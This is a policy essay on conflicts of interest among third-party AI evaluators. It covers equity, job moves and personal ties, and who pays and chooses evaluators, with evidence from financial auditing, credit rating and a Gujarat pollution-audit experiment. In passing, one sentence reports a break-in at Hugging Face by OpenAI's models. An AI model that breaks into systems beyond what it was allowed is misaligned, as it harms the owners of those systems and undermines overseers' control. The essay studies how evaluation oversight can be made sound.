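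The argument about other safeguards is convincing, but it supports giving information to an authority that can act on it. It doesn't show that a disclosure paragraph at the end of a report protects the reader. The separate justification for public disclosure is that it lets outsiders check whether the authority did its job.

Disclosing a conflict takes little effort, but the experiments give some reason to fear that people who have done so will feel freer to act on the conflict. Organisations may react similarly. A developer could hire an evaluator that depends on it for half its income, publish that fact and tell critics that it has been fully transparent. One way to discourage this would be to require the evaluator to publish, next to each serious conflict, what it did to limit the effect, or "none" if it did nothing.

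## Rules on shares, jobs and personal ties

Rules on shares, jobs and personal ties set out in advance when an evaluator should keep someone off an assessment. An evaluator that publishes how it handled each conflict of interest will sometimes have to report that it did this. The rules apply to individuals, so they don't address the evaluator's own income or its need for access.

AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, is the closest thing to a common rule. METR staff helped to write it, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025). For individuals, AEF-1 relies mainly on disclosure. The evaluator must have "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation", and the checklist that evaluators fill in includes more specific questions. This wording apparently allows an evaluator to comply by reporting a team member's conflict, without removing that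 person.

Evaluators also have their own policies. Transluce publishes one on independence and transparency, and METR promises to mitigate conflicts where possible and to disclose in its reports any that remain. METR's staff decide which conflicts matter by asking what a reasonable outsider would think. This test can catch a job offer or a friendship that no list mentions, but people are probably too forgiving when they judge themselves, as the survey of medical guideline authors suggested. METR could ask someone outside the organisation to apply the test.

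### Shares

Shares are the simplest interest to regulate, because a person either owns them or doesn't and can usually sell them. Apollo Research recuses anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they are evaluating. Brundage and colleagues would bar only lead auditors from holding direct equity and would have the others disclose it. Their rule keeps more experts available, but Apollo's is safer for a small team, where someone other than the lead may run the decisive test.

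Limiting the ban to direct holdings matters more as developers go public. Once Anthropic's shares trade publicly, an evaluator with an ordinary pension fund may indirectly own some without knowing it. A ban on indirect holdings would exclude nearly everyone over an interest worth a few dollars.

Former employees may find it hard to comply with a rule that they sell their shares, because private companies often restrict who can buy them and staff may have to wait for a sale that the company organises. A developer could then influence when a former employee becomes eligible to evaluate it. The evaluation organisation could keep her off that developer's models until she has sold her shares, but let her test other companies' models. She would still have a reason to be hard on the developer's competitors, so someone else should make any comparison between them and the developer.

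A share ban also doesn't cover shares that someone expects to receive. An evaluator who owns no shares but hopes for a job with a large equity grant at the company they assess may have more at stake than a colleague who holds $5,000 of its stock.

### Jobs before, during and after an evaluation

AEF-1's checklist includes a question about whether anyone working on the evaluation "simultaneously" works for the developer or a direct competitor. Bak-Coleman objects that an evaluator could truthfully answer no even if one of those people had left the developer last week, had just finished a consulting contract or had a pending job offer. He contrasts this with scientific journals. *PNAS*, for example, treats competing interests from the 48 months before submission as relevant.

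He is right that the question's wording covers none of the three situations. But AEF-1's general duty to disclose potential conflicts has no time limit, and a reader would naturally take it to cover a pending job offer. AEF-1 therefore doesn't permit evaluators to hide the offer, but it makes the offer easy to leave out, because people filling in a form tend to answer only the questions on it. The Danish guideline authors who left out their company ties had probably never been asked about them. Adding the words "or in the past four years, or in discussions about future work" would fix most of the problem.

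Bak-Coleman also complains that AEF-1 ignores decades of research on conflicts of interest. By his count, almost all of its 39 references concern AI, and about a third are to its authors' own work. He points out that the medical journal editors' policy is about one page long. Length is a weak objection, since AEF-1 also covers access and transparency. The missing look-back period is a better objection, because anyone copying a standard journal form would have included one.

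Bak-Coleman gives three examples from published evaluations. The best known comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). One of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job while METR was working on the assessment. Bak-Coleman's source is the report's disclosure section, where METR correctly answered "No" on simultaneous employment and also mentioned the talks, which the question didn't require.

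METR deserves credit for the disclosure, but readers can't do much with it. Much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, according to METR, and Anthropic redacted most of what the evaluators found most informative. Hoping for a job could easily affect how an evaluator interprets such evidence without the evaluator noticing, and outsiders could not detect the effect by checking the data. That doesn't mean it happened. The job talks would matter less if the evaluator gathered documents than if they chose between the interpretations, and a colleague with no such talks under way could have reviewed the choice. Readers would learn much more from a disclosure that gave the person's role, the dates of the talks and the name of the reviewer than from one that mentioned only the talks.

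The second example is Tom Cunningham, who left OpenAI and joined METR. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, which evaluated OpenAI among others, credits him under "Evaluations and infrastructure", but its AEF-1 checklist does not mention his earlier job. Bak-Coleman links to a post by Cunningham dated September 2025, which suggests a gap of about eight months between his move and the report. Cunningham had written publicly about the move, so he was not concealing it, but readers of the report would have had to know where to find what he wrote.

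The third is Luke Hewitt, who consulted for OpenAI on the risk of AI persuading people and is listed as a contributor to the system card for its model GPT-4o. He later co-wrote a Transluce report evaluating how models, including GPT-4o, behave in conversations about mental health. His past fee is probably a smaller concern than his part in the original assessment, because someone who helped assess a model may be slow to find that the assessment missed something. But persuasion and mental health are different enough that he may never have had to judge his own work.

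Bak-Coleman does not show that any of the three changed a finding. But all three were relevant by the standards of an ordinary journal, and the checklist question about jobs would not have revealed any of them.

### Cooling-off periods in auditing and credit rating

Financial auditors have worked under detailed rules on job moves since the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 set a cooling-off period, a fixed time that must pass between working for a company and assessing it, in either order. An audit firm may not audit a company whose chief executive, finance chief, controller or chief accounting officer worked for the firm and took part in the company's audit during the previous year.

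One year is short. The rule that followed the Enron scandal would not have applied to the company's chief accounting officer, Richard Causey, who had come from its auditor, Arthur Andersen, but had joined Enron in 1991.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, restricts people who move in the other direction, from company to auditor. They may not take part in auditing any period during which the company employed them. The limit depends on whose work they would be checking rather than on a fixed number of months. The accounting profession's code requires an auditor who is considering a job with a client to tell the firm promptly and leave the audit until the talks have ended. Under that rule, the METR evaluator would have had to leave the Anthropic assessment.

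The evidence on whether these moves make auditors lenient is mixed. *Former Audit Partners and Abnormal Accruals* (Menon and Williams, 2004) found that companies with a former partner of their audit firm as an officer or director reported larger abnormal accruals, meaning the part of profit that depends on accounting estimates and that normal business conditions don't explain. The auditors may have gone easy on a former colleague, or the former partner may have known exactly how much the rules allowed. *The Auditor-to-Client Revolving Door and Earnings Quality* (Geiger, North and O'Connell, 2005) found no clear sign of worse accounts at companies that hired finance executives straight from their auditor. Both studies concern people who had already moved.

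Credit rating is a closer parallel to the METR case. Rating agencies grade how likely a company is to repay its debts, and their analysts sometimes go to work for companies they have graded. In *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (2016), Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia compared these analysts' ratings with other agencies' ratings of the same companies. Analysts inflated their future employers' ratings before changing jobs, but there was no sign that they inflated the ratings of other companies.

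This is better evidence than most of the medical studies provide. An analyst who was generous by habit would have favored every company, and an improving company would have impressed the other agencies too. But the evidence covers only analysts who eventually took the job, and those who discussed a job with a company and stayed may have behaved differently.

The prospect of a better job can also make people work harder. In *The Job Rating Game*, Kempf (2020) found that the chance of moving to an investment bank made rating analysts more accurate on balance, presumably because banks want to hire accurate analysts. An AI evaluator who hopes a developer will hire her has a similar reason to be careful. The risk of bias is greatest when she is assessing a particular developer she wants to work for. A sensible rule would therefore allow general career ambitions but apply from the first conversation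 about a specific job.

When an analyst leaves a rating agency to work for a company she helped to rate in the previous year, American law also requires the agency to review whether her conflict of interest influenced the rating, and to revise it if necessary. AI evaluators could copy this rule with little effort. When a developer hired someone who had assessed it in the past year, a former colleague at the evaluator would review the logs and publish a short note on the result.

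A ban on taking the job would be harder to arrange. Many evaluators and developers are in California, where the law voids most agreements that restrict whom people can work for. Sarbanes-Oxley avoids this problem by disqualifying the audit firm and leaving the individual free to move. In AI, however, a developer could exploit such a rule to get rid of an evaluator it disliked by hiring one of its staff. The look-back review doesn't give developers that option.

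Audit rules also limit how long one person may work on a client's audit. The lead partner and the partner who reviews the work must leave after five years and stay away for another five. Other partners with a significant role must leave after seven years and stay away for two. *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?* (Lennox, Wu and Zhang, 2014) found that auditors in China corrected companies' draft accounts more often in a departing partner's last year and in the new partner's first. The departing partners seem to have become stricter because someone else was about to see their work.

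Rotation would suit embedded evaluators, who are the most likely to grow friendly with a developer's staff. Anthropic, for example, is giving six people from METR employee-like access. A five-year term would be too long in a field where the models change every few months. METR might instead replace two of the six each year. The newcomers would need time to learn the company's systems, but the four who stayed could teach them.

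None of these rules burdens financial auditing much, because the United States has hundreds of thousands of licensed accountants and a large firm can usually replace one within days. Irwin (2026), in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, quotes Kevin Frazier, a law professor who teaches some of the skills AI auditors need, as saying that "the AI universe is a very small one". With so few people available, a one-year exclusion from AI auditing can mean that nobody does the work.

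### Relatives and close friends

AEF-1 addresses direct equity held by an evaluator's spouse, spousal equivalent or dependants. Bak-Coleman argues that this is too narrow. In his invented case of the brother who evaluates his sister's AI company, the brother has also given her his old shares, and no specific question on the checklist would reveal it. The general duty to disclose would presumably apply here too, since few people would think it irrelevant that an evaluator's sister runs the company.

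The SEC has a similar list for shares, but it adds rules for a wider circle of relatives. No one on an audit may have a parent, child or sibling who keeps the client's accounts or helps to oversee its financial reporting, including as a board member. Nor may they have a sibling who owns more than 5% of the client. The sister would be disqualifying on both counts. AEF-1 could add parents, siblings and adult children without requiring evaluators to check more distant relatives, such as cousins.

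Dates matter when judging an evaluator's personal ties. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended.

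That is a good answer to the charge that an investigator was married to a board member at the time. It doesn't show whether either of them expected the appointment, and an expected interest can also be a conflict. The investigator could have answered this by giving the date OpenAI first approached her husband. She should not take part in any later assessment of OpenAI while he is on the board.

Friendship is harder to define, although American regulators have occasionally punished auditors for getting too close to clients. In 2016 the accounting firm Ernst & Young agreed to pay $9.3 million to settle two SEC cases. In one, an audit partner had a romantic relationship with the client's chief accounting officer. In the other, a partner had become so close to a client's finance chief that their travel and entertainment cost more than $100,000. The SEC could prove the second case partly because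 it could demand expense records. Nobody has that power over AI evaluators, so evaluators have to rely on their staff to report friendships and on their managers to assign work accordingly.

### Shared offices and shared beliefs

METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) praises METR for admitting this but concludes that it is not meaningfully independent of Anthropic. He argues that under the standard for accountants, METR would probably have to recuse itself as an organisation. An accountant who had dated or lived with the people she was auditing would generally count as conflicted.

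The comparison is fair, but the conclusion goes further than the evidence. "Strong social ties" could mean former housemates or people who have lunch together, and METR did not say in its statement how many of the six people inside Anthropic have any. METR can replace two people if only two have such ties, but if all six and their managers do, Gyges is right that reassigning staff won't help. METR could settle much of the argument by publishing the numbers without naming anyone. Gyges also argues that METR is too small and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time, and both problems would remain even if METR's staff had no friends in the industry.

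Critics more often object to evaluators' links to effective altruism. According to Curi, some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too close to the top AI companies, and critics have singled out people at METR for their ties to the movement. AI companies and safety officials reply that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that former employees of developers are well suited to evaluating models.

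Critics often fail to distinguish two possible effects of this shared background. An evaluator who believes that AI may cause a catastrophe has a reason to look hard for danger, so she may exaggerate it and make her reports on every company too alarming. She may also trust people at a developer who share her fears, and accept their explanations more readily than a competitor's, which would make her reports on that developer too favorable. An investor who owned shares only in that developer would worry about exaggerated danger, while a voter would probably worry more about favoritism.

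Bak-Coleman expects defenders to reply that former OpenAI or Anthropic employees have sold their shares or changed their minds. He says this misses his point, which is about the structure of the whole system and whether the public will accept it as legitimate. No personnel rule could satisfy that objection. Recusal only works if somebody without the conflict can take over, and a team whose members all share an outlook has no such person. Asking applicants about their beliefs would be intrusive and might mostly exclude people who have thought about the risks.

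Using several evaluators with different backgrounds would do more, because they are less likely to all miss the same dangers. If three evaluators each miss 20% of the dangers in a model and their mistakes are unrelated, all three will miss the same danger only 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). But if half of each evaluator's misses come from a shared assumption, such as that a model can't do a certain kind of task, all three will miss just over 10% of the dangers. Adding a fourth evaluator might reduce that figure a lot, but only if the new evaluator doesn't share the assumption.

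The numbers are invented. A drawback of a mixed group is that four evaluators will raise more false alarms than one if any of them can raise an alarm alone. The group therefore needs to publish each evaluator's findings and explain the disagreements, because a vote would hide a problem that only one evaluator noticed.

Forum AI's *How We Pick the Right Experts to Evaluate AI* argues instead that having independent thinkers who can understand people they disagree with matters more than a perfectly balanced headcount of viewpoints. This has some merit, since two partisans from opposite sides may cancel each other out. But independence of mind is hard to verify from outside, and Forum AI is describing its own selection process. The company also names its experts, arguing that people with public reputations have more to lose by giving in to pressure. But an expert may care most about her peers'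 opinion, and if they all share her outlook, she may protect her reputation by agreeing with them.

Developers have begun to use a wider range of evaluators. Anthropic is working with METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early discussions with Hugging Face. Accenture has few links to effective altruism, but it has a business partnership with Anthropic, so its tie is commercial rather than social. Using evaluators with different ties can still help if they examine the same question, because friends of the staff and business partners have different reasons to be lenient. If METR studies loss of control and Accenture studies something else, neither can correct for the other's leniency.

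Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese developers review each other's models. Competitors have the skills and would certainly not be biased in each other's favor. But they would have a reason to exaggerate each other's faults and to copy what they saw, which is probably why some people think this is unlikely to happen.

### A specialist who left six months ago

Suppose a chemist spent four years at a frontier developer, left six months ago and has sold all her shares. She is one of five people able to run a difficult test of whether a model can help someone make a chemical weapon. An evaluator wants her to run it on her former employer's new model. The rules differ on whether she would be allowed to.

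| Rule | Decision |
| --- | --- |
| AEF-1's question about simultaneous employment | She can take part, and the general duty suggests disclosing her old job |
| Apollo Research's rule on financial interests | She can take part if the company owes her nothing more |
| Brundage and colleagues' rule on direct equity | She can lead the evaluation |
| A 48-month look-back like that of *PNAS* | She must disclose her old job |
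| METR's reasonable-person test | It depends on what she did there |
| A one-year cooling-off period | She must wait another six months |
| The SEC's rule for a client's former employees | She can't assess anything made while she worked there |

The one-year rule is the easiest to apply, but it produces poor results. It would exclude her for another seven months even if she had worked in a different department and never touched the model, and then admit her even if she had designed the model's safeguards. The SEC's approach makes more sense because it depends on whether she would be checking her own work. But if applied literally, it would rule out her assessing almost everything the developer had made in four years. A better version for AI would bar her from assessing models, tests and safeguards that she had worked on or supervised.

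A specialist who has sold her shares in a former employer may still have other ties to it. In 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had pressed departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped the practice. An evaluator should ask to see any such agreement before hiring a specialist, since someone who can't legally criticise her old employer is no use in this role. It should also ask whether she left on bad terms, because a grudge could affect her judgement as much as loyalty could.

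If two of the other four specialists work for the developer and one works for a competitor, excluding the chemist leaves one person to run the test and nobody independent to check his work. If he is busy, a less experienced tester will have to run it and may fail to uncover what the model can do. Excluding the chemist would then have led to a report that the model seemed safe, the kind of favourable result the rule was meant to prevent.

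Irwin reports that a Massachusetts bill would require independent evaluations of catastrophic risk roughly every four months. Under a one-year cooling-off period, each specialist who left a developer would miss about three rounds, and the chemist would still miss one or two.

The evaluator should probably use her, as long as she did not build anything under test. The remaining independent specialist could set the number of attempts and the score that counts as dangerous before she starts. She would save complete logs, and he would repeat a sample of the tasks, including some where she reported that the model had failed. Those reported failures matter most because a lenient tester would usually go wrong by giving up too soon. She would agree to report any approach from her old employer immediately and to stop work if she wanted to pursue it. This might take a few days of his time, compared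 with six months of waiting.

An evaluator should not let someone who designed a safeguard test it, even though few other people can do the work. The evaluator could still interview the designer about how the safeguard works and where they would attack it, then have somebody else try those attacks and a few the designer didn't mention.

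## Who pays the evaluator and who chooses it

Even if an evaluator keeps everyone with a conflict of interest off an assessment, it may still need the developer's next contract to pay its staff. Under the company-pays model, the assessed company chooses and pays its evaluator. Three separate questions matter here: whose money pays the evaluator, who selects it, and whether its pay or future work depends on its findings. Critics usually object to the company paying, which concerns only the first question.

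The party that pays an evaluator need not be the one that chooses it. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from British finance. The Financial Conduct Authority can require a firm to undergo a review by an outside expert. The firm always pays, but the regulator may choose the expert itself. A charity could instead pay for an AI evaluation and let the developer choose the evaluator, but the evaluator would still have a reason to please the developer. A contract can also guarantee the full fee whatever the result, but that doesn't guarantee the evaluator will be hired again the next year.

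### What an honest report can cost

A simple model shows why future work matters. A developer pays an evaluator a fee F for each yearly assessment and renews the contract with probability p after a clean report and q after an adverse one. The discount factor d is what a dollar received next year is worth today, so if d = 0.9, that dollar is worth 90 cents now.

An evaluator that always writes clean reports gets F this year and has a probability p of being in the same position next year. The relationship is therefore worth V = F + dpV, which rearranges to V = F/(1 − dp). One adverse report lowers the chance of renewal from p to q, so honesty costs:

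d(p − q)F / (1 − dp)

Suppose the annual fee F is $1 million, the chance of renewal is p = 0.9 after a favorable report and q = 0.5 after an adverse one, and the annual discount factor d is 0.9. The relationship is then worth about $5.3 million to the evaluator, and an honest adverse report costs it about $1.9 million, or nearly two years' fees. The evaluator faces this pressure even if the developer has threatened no one, as long as it believes that an adverse report makes renewal less likely.

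The threat of a penalty can offset this cost, but the penalty has to be large. If a false clean report has a 10% chance of coming to light, it takes a penalty of about $19 million to deter it. Few evaluators could pay that much. A ban on all further work would not be enough to deter an evaluator with only one client, because the future fees it would lose are worth about $4.3 million today. The chance of detection would have to exceed 44% (1 − q/p) for a ban alone to work. An evaluator with five such clients would lose about $21 million, so it would have good reason to be honest even with a 10% chance of detection.

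If someone other than the developer assigns the work, and the findings don't affect the next assignment, then p = q and the evaluator loses no future fees by reporting honestly, even if the developer pays for everything. But an assigned evaluator also needs to expect regular work. If p and q are both 0.1, its future fees are worth only about $100,000, so a ban would be a weak deterrent.

The numbers are invented. Because a fee is not all profit, an evaluator that could quickly find other work for its staff would lose less. A developer may want a strict evaluator if its customers or regulators ignore lenient ones, which would bring q closer to p. The model also covers the opposite bias, since a donor who is more likely to renew a grant after an alarming report gives the evaluator a reason to exaggerate danger.

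### An experiment with factory auditors in India

The best evidence on changing these incentives comes from Gujarat, a heavily industrial Indian state. In 1996 its High Court ordered certain polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, whose measurements went to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

The scheme already required auditors to have technical qualifications and to be recertified every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the Board could decertify a firm that filed false reports. None of these safeguards worked well. Auditors and plants told Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, less than the cost of taking the measurements (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

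Working with the Board, the researchers took all 473 eligible plants around the state's two largest cities and randomly put about half of them under a new system for 2009 and 2010. It made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900) per plant. Plants outside the new system reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees.
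- Engineering colleges made back-checks on a random 20% of readings. They arrived unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor, and measured the same pollutants in the same places.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the worst quarter received 35,000.

The researchers also back-checked some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. There, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. Auditors seem to have made up many numbers just below the limit, where a plant would look compliant without looking suspiciously clean. The pattern is clearest for particulates, the soot and dust from a plant's boiler. The table gives the share of particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the limit.

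| | Auditors' reports | Back-checks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, the new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution at plants in the new one, so the result can't be due to better auditors joining the new system.

Pollution was also lower at plants in the new system. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was down by 0.21 standard deviations, which J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts at 28%. Most of the improvement was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, while the share of readings within the limit barely rose. The Board mostly reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for plants far above the limit, so those plants had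 the most to lose from an accurate report. An AI evaluation may change a developer's behaviour much less if nobody is ready to act on the findings.

### Why the parts are hard to separate

The experiment tested the changes as a package because the sample was too small to test each one separately. In the model, random assignment made p equal to q, back-checks raised the chance of detection, and higher pay gave auditors more to lose. The money also came from a new source, a central pool the researchers had raised for the study, so the results don't show whether a pool funded by the plants would have worked as well.

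Two findings give clues about the effects of individual parts of the new system. Reported pollution in the new system jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, although something else could have changed at the same time. Auditors whose work at an old-system plant had recently been back-checked also became more accurate at such plants, presumably because they realised they could be checked again.

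Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. An assigned auditor whom nobody checks can take a bribe. With back-checks alone, plants still hire the auditors, who therefore have a reason to seek a reputation for leniency. And an assigned auditor whose fee doesn't cover the cost of measuring has a reason not to measure.

Gujarat adopted only part of the package. The Board's leaders approved the reforms in 2012 and introduced random assignment and fixed fees in 2015, after the court agreed. Plants now pay the fixed fee themselves. But 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) reports that the Board still had not introduced on-site back-checks four years later. A former official said it had taken up only the suggestions that were "practicable". Without back-checks, the Board lacks the most direct way to check whether the reformed system still produces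 honest reports.

India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has issued national rules that require environmental auditors to be assigned at random. The rules leave fees to later guidelines. Two other clauses still mention audits assigned by the project owner, so it is unclear whether owners can keep choosing auditors for some of the work.

The effect would probably be smaller in AI. Many Gujarat auditors apparently skipped the measurements altogether, and AI evaluators are probably much more honest, so there is less dishonesty to remove. A back-checker in Gujarat could also use the same instruments on the same chimney, whereas if two AI evaluators disagree about whether a model is hiding its intentions, one may be better at the test. Back-checks would work best for tests with clear scores, and the developer would have to keep the same version of the model available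 so that a second evaluator could rerun a sample of the tasks.

Random assignment also needs several capable candidates. The Gujarat experiment began with 42 audit firms, but some AI tests have only two or three possible evaluators. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors need a lot of time to learn a client's systems, which would suit evaluators working inside a developer.

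### Credit ratings: changing only the payer

Credit rating agencies once charged investors for their ratings. In 1974, Standard & Poor's (S&P) began charging the companies that issue bonds instead, four years after its competitor Moody's did (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011). Their paper, *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. S&P gave lower ratings than Moody's while only Moody's charged issuers, and the difference disappeared once S&P charged them too. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds with higher expected fees or weaker credit, where it had the most reason to be generous.

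But higher ratings aren't necessarily worse. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that after agencies started charging issuers, their default predictions became more accurate and timely relative to those of investor-paid agencies. Perhaps companies shared more information with an agency they were paying. Both findings could be right if the agencies learned more about companies overall but still rated their most valuable clients too generously. An AI developer might similarly give better access to an evaluator it had hired.

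Investors who pay for ratings have interests of their own. Egan-Jones, an American agency, gets most of its revenue from subscriptions by large investors. *Conflicts of interest in subscriber-paid credit ratings* found that its ratings were more optimistic and less accurate for companies that more of its clients had invested in. In an experiment described in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018), participants gave a company higher ratings when an important client would profit from a rise in its value, and lower ratings when the client had bet against it. The bias was smaller when the company had more sophisticated investors, who were presumably better able to spot a bad rating.

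*Are investor-paid credit ratings superior?* (Qin and Zhou, 2025) compared the investor-paid agency Egan-Jones with three issuer-paid agencies and found that neither payment model produced stricter or more accurate ratings overall. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch, which issuers also pay, was less strict and no more accurate. This suggests that differences between agencies can matter more than who pays them.

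Having customers pay for AI evaluations may not be enough to make evaluators independent, because customers also prefer some findings to others. A bank that had already built its services on a model might not want to hear that the model was unsafe, though it would probably be less biased than the developer.

Issuers' power to choose their rating agency seems to have caused much of the damage before the 2008 financial crisis. According to Kalkar and colleagues, a bank that did not get the top rating for a bundle of mortgages could take it to another agency. *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025) notes that S&P and Moody's later settled with the US government over inflated ratings of this kind. In 2008 New York's attorney general reached an agreement that made issuers pay agencies upfront. This protected an agency's fee for the current job, but issuers could still go elsewhere next time.

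Two US senators, Al Franken and Roger Wicker, proposed a board that would choose which credit rating agency first rated certain securities, according to InvestmentNews' *Credit raters favor companies that pay them the most*. But in 2013 Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform, in any market, that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors. Assigning assessors is therefore an old idea, but there is little experience with it at scale.

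### Three proposals for AI

Kalkar and colleagues propose a compulsory fund for independent verification organisations (IVOs), expert bodies licensed to verify AI systems against set requirements. A separate body, inside or outside government, would decide which organisations qualify. A separately governed administrator would collect developers' fees, choose an IVO for each job and pay it. Neither developers nor IVOs could take part in governing the administrator.

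IVOs would bid by submitting evaluation plans. The administrator would reject technically weak plans before comparing costs, so that the cheapest evaluator did not automatically win. A developer could object to an IVO for a documented conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications, but could not choose its own evaluator. The administrator would pay the IVO for reaching agreed milestones, such as delivering its evidence, and would not see the findings, so it could not reward a particular result. IVOs would also get no bonus for finding more failures, since that would give them a reason to exaggerate problems.

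The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes that a federal clearinghouse accredit auditors and assign them to developers. Developers would choose whether to join, and those that did would pay the fees. A plan published in Tech Policy Press relies on industry to start a fund voluntarily. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, would bring together the founding members and supply the initial money. Each company might then contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million at 2025 levels. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, which would select and pay the assessors and rotate them after a set period.

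| | Kalkar and colleagues | Federation of American Scientists | Tech Policy Press |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who pays | Developers, by law | Developers that opt in | Developers, voluntarily, perhaps with charities |
| Who chooses the evaluator | A separate administrator | A federal clearinghouse | The fund |
| Can a developer stay out? | No | Yes | Yes |

All three proposals would take the choice of evaluator away from developers. Under the voluntary ones, though, a company that dislikes its reports could stop paying. Each evaluator would feel less pressure than if it risked losing a direct contract, because no single evaluator would bear the whole loss. But the fund's managers might avoid assigning an evaluator who could drive away a company that supplied a third of their budget. Requiring several years' contributions in advance would help.

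A compulsory fund solves this problem but needs a law and a trustworthy administrator. Kalkar and colleagues want the administrator to consider reviews of an IVO's earlier work when assigning new work. This resembles Gujarat's accuracy pay and is a good reason for p and q to differ, as long as the reviews measure accuracy. But it also gives the reviewers some of the power that developers used to have. An IVO might be reluctant to report a risk if it knew its reviewers considered that risk overblown.

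Government control would bring political pressure. The Federation of American Scientists worries that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies more open to partisan influence, yet the clearinghouse it proposes would be federal. An administration friendly to one developer could try to influence who evaluates that developer. Drawing names at random from a published list of qualified evaluators would make this harder, because outsiders could check the list and the draw.

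Sometimes the list would be very short. If only three evaluators could test a model's hacking abilities, one might earn most of its income from the developer and another might be fully booked. Always assigning the third would give it steady work, but would leave nobody to replace it if its work were poor. The administrator could pay a university to train a new team, which Kalkar and colleagues' fund would allow through grants for training and new entrants. In the meantime, it could have the evaluator with ties to the developer rerun a sample of the third evaluator's tests, since any disagreement would show which results to check.

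### What existing funds show

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private nonprofit that oversees auditors in the United States, supports itself with compulsory fees from public companies and brokers. The SEC approves its budget. These fees pay for overseeing auditors, but companies still choose and pay the auditors themselves. The PCAOB is therefore a good precedent for collecting money, but not for assigning evaluators.

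The US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor vehicle industry jointly fund the Health Effects Institute, which studies the effects of air pollution. Committees independent of these sponsors oversee and review its research. Joint funding by a regulator and an industry is useful because the two often want different answers. But the institute studies pollution in general, which car makers may find easier to accept than a report on whether one company can release its newest product.

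Meta created a trust to fund its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what users may post. The trust started with $130 million to cover six years, and Meta could not take the money back. The trust, not Meta, holds the members' contracts, and trustees must agree before anyone ends a contract early. This protects a member who criticises Meta. But the Board still needs Meta to add money from time to time, so it has a reason to worry about the next payment. A trust that funded AI evaluators would have the same weakness unless the first payment was large enough to last indefinitely or the law required later ones.

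### Who would earn money from the new system

Some of the people proposing these funds could benefit from them. The Kalkar paper discloses that two of the four people who wrote it organise the Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation, which provides shared testing methods and infrastructure. The proposed fund would give grants for shared methods, so the Forum would be a natural applicant. The paper also argues that IVOs should test AI in everyday use, as the Forum does, as well as for catastrophic risks.

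Alejandro Tlaie, who co-wrote the Tech Policy Press plan, worked at SaferAI on tools for measuring AI-related hacking risks. An assessment fund might well create demand for such tools.

These interests are a reason to look carefully at what the fund would pay for, but they don't make the proposals wrong, because the people who know how evaluation works usually earn their living from it. A law creating the fund could bar the people who designed its grant programme from applying during its first two years. Kalkar and colleagues already say that applicants should not vote on awards.

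### Donors, charities and free credits

An evaluator that isn't paid directly by the companies it assesses can still receive their money through someone else. The FDA has this problem with the patient and consumer representatives on its advisory committees, who rarely take money from drug companies themselves but may belong to groups that do.

Kanter and Mankowitz examined 234 voting meetings from 2013 to 2022. At 38% of them, at least one representative was active in an organisation that took drug-company money that year. At 11%, the money came from the company whose drug was under review. These are probably underestimates, since Kanter and Mankowitz assumed an organisation had no such donors if they could not identify any. At the meetings, the representatives often did not disclose their ties to the organisations. The FDA's form covers such ties only in a small section called "Other Involvements".

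The study did not test whether the ties changed any votes, but it shows that indirect funding can be common even in a system with detailed rules on direct payments. An AI evaluator should therefore name the donors behind its grants where it can, and disclose whether they own part of a developer.

Bak-Coleman, who objects to evaluators funded by AI investors' charities, expects defenders to reply that some billionaires have given their shares to charities. This would stop the donor from profiting personally, but it could give the charity a stake in the developer. If a charity owned $1 billion of a developer's shares and gave an evaluator $5 million a year, a report that lowered the share price by 5% would cost the charity $50 million, or ten years of grants. The charity could avoid this conflict by selling the shares. If it kept them, it could commit to the grants several years ahead and let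 people who don't manage its investments decide on them.

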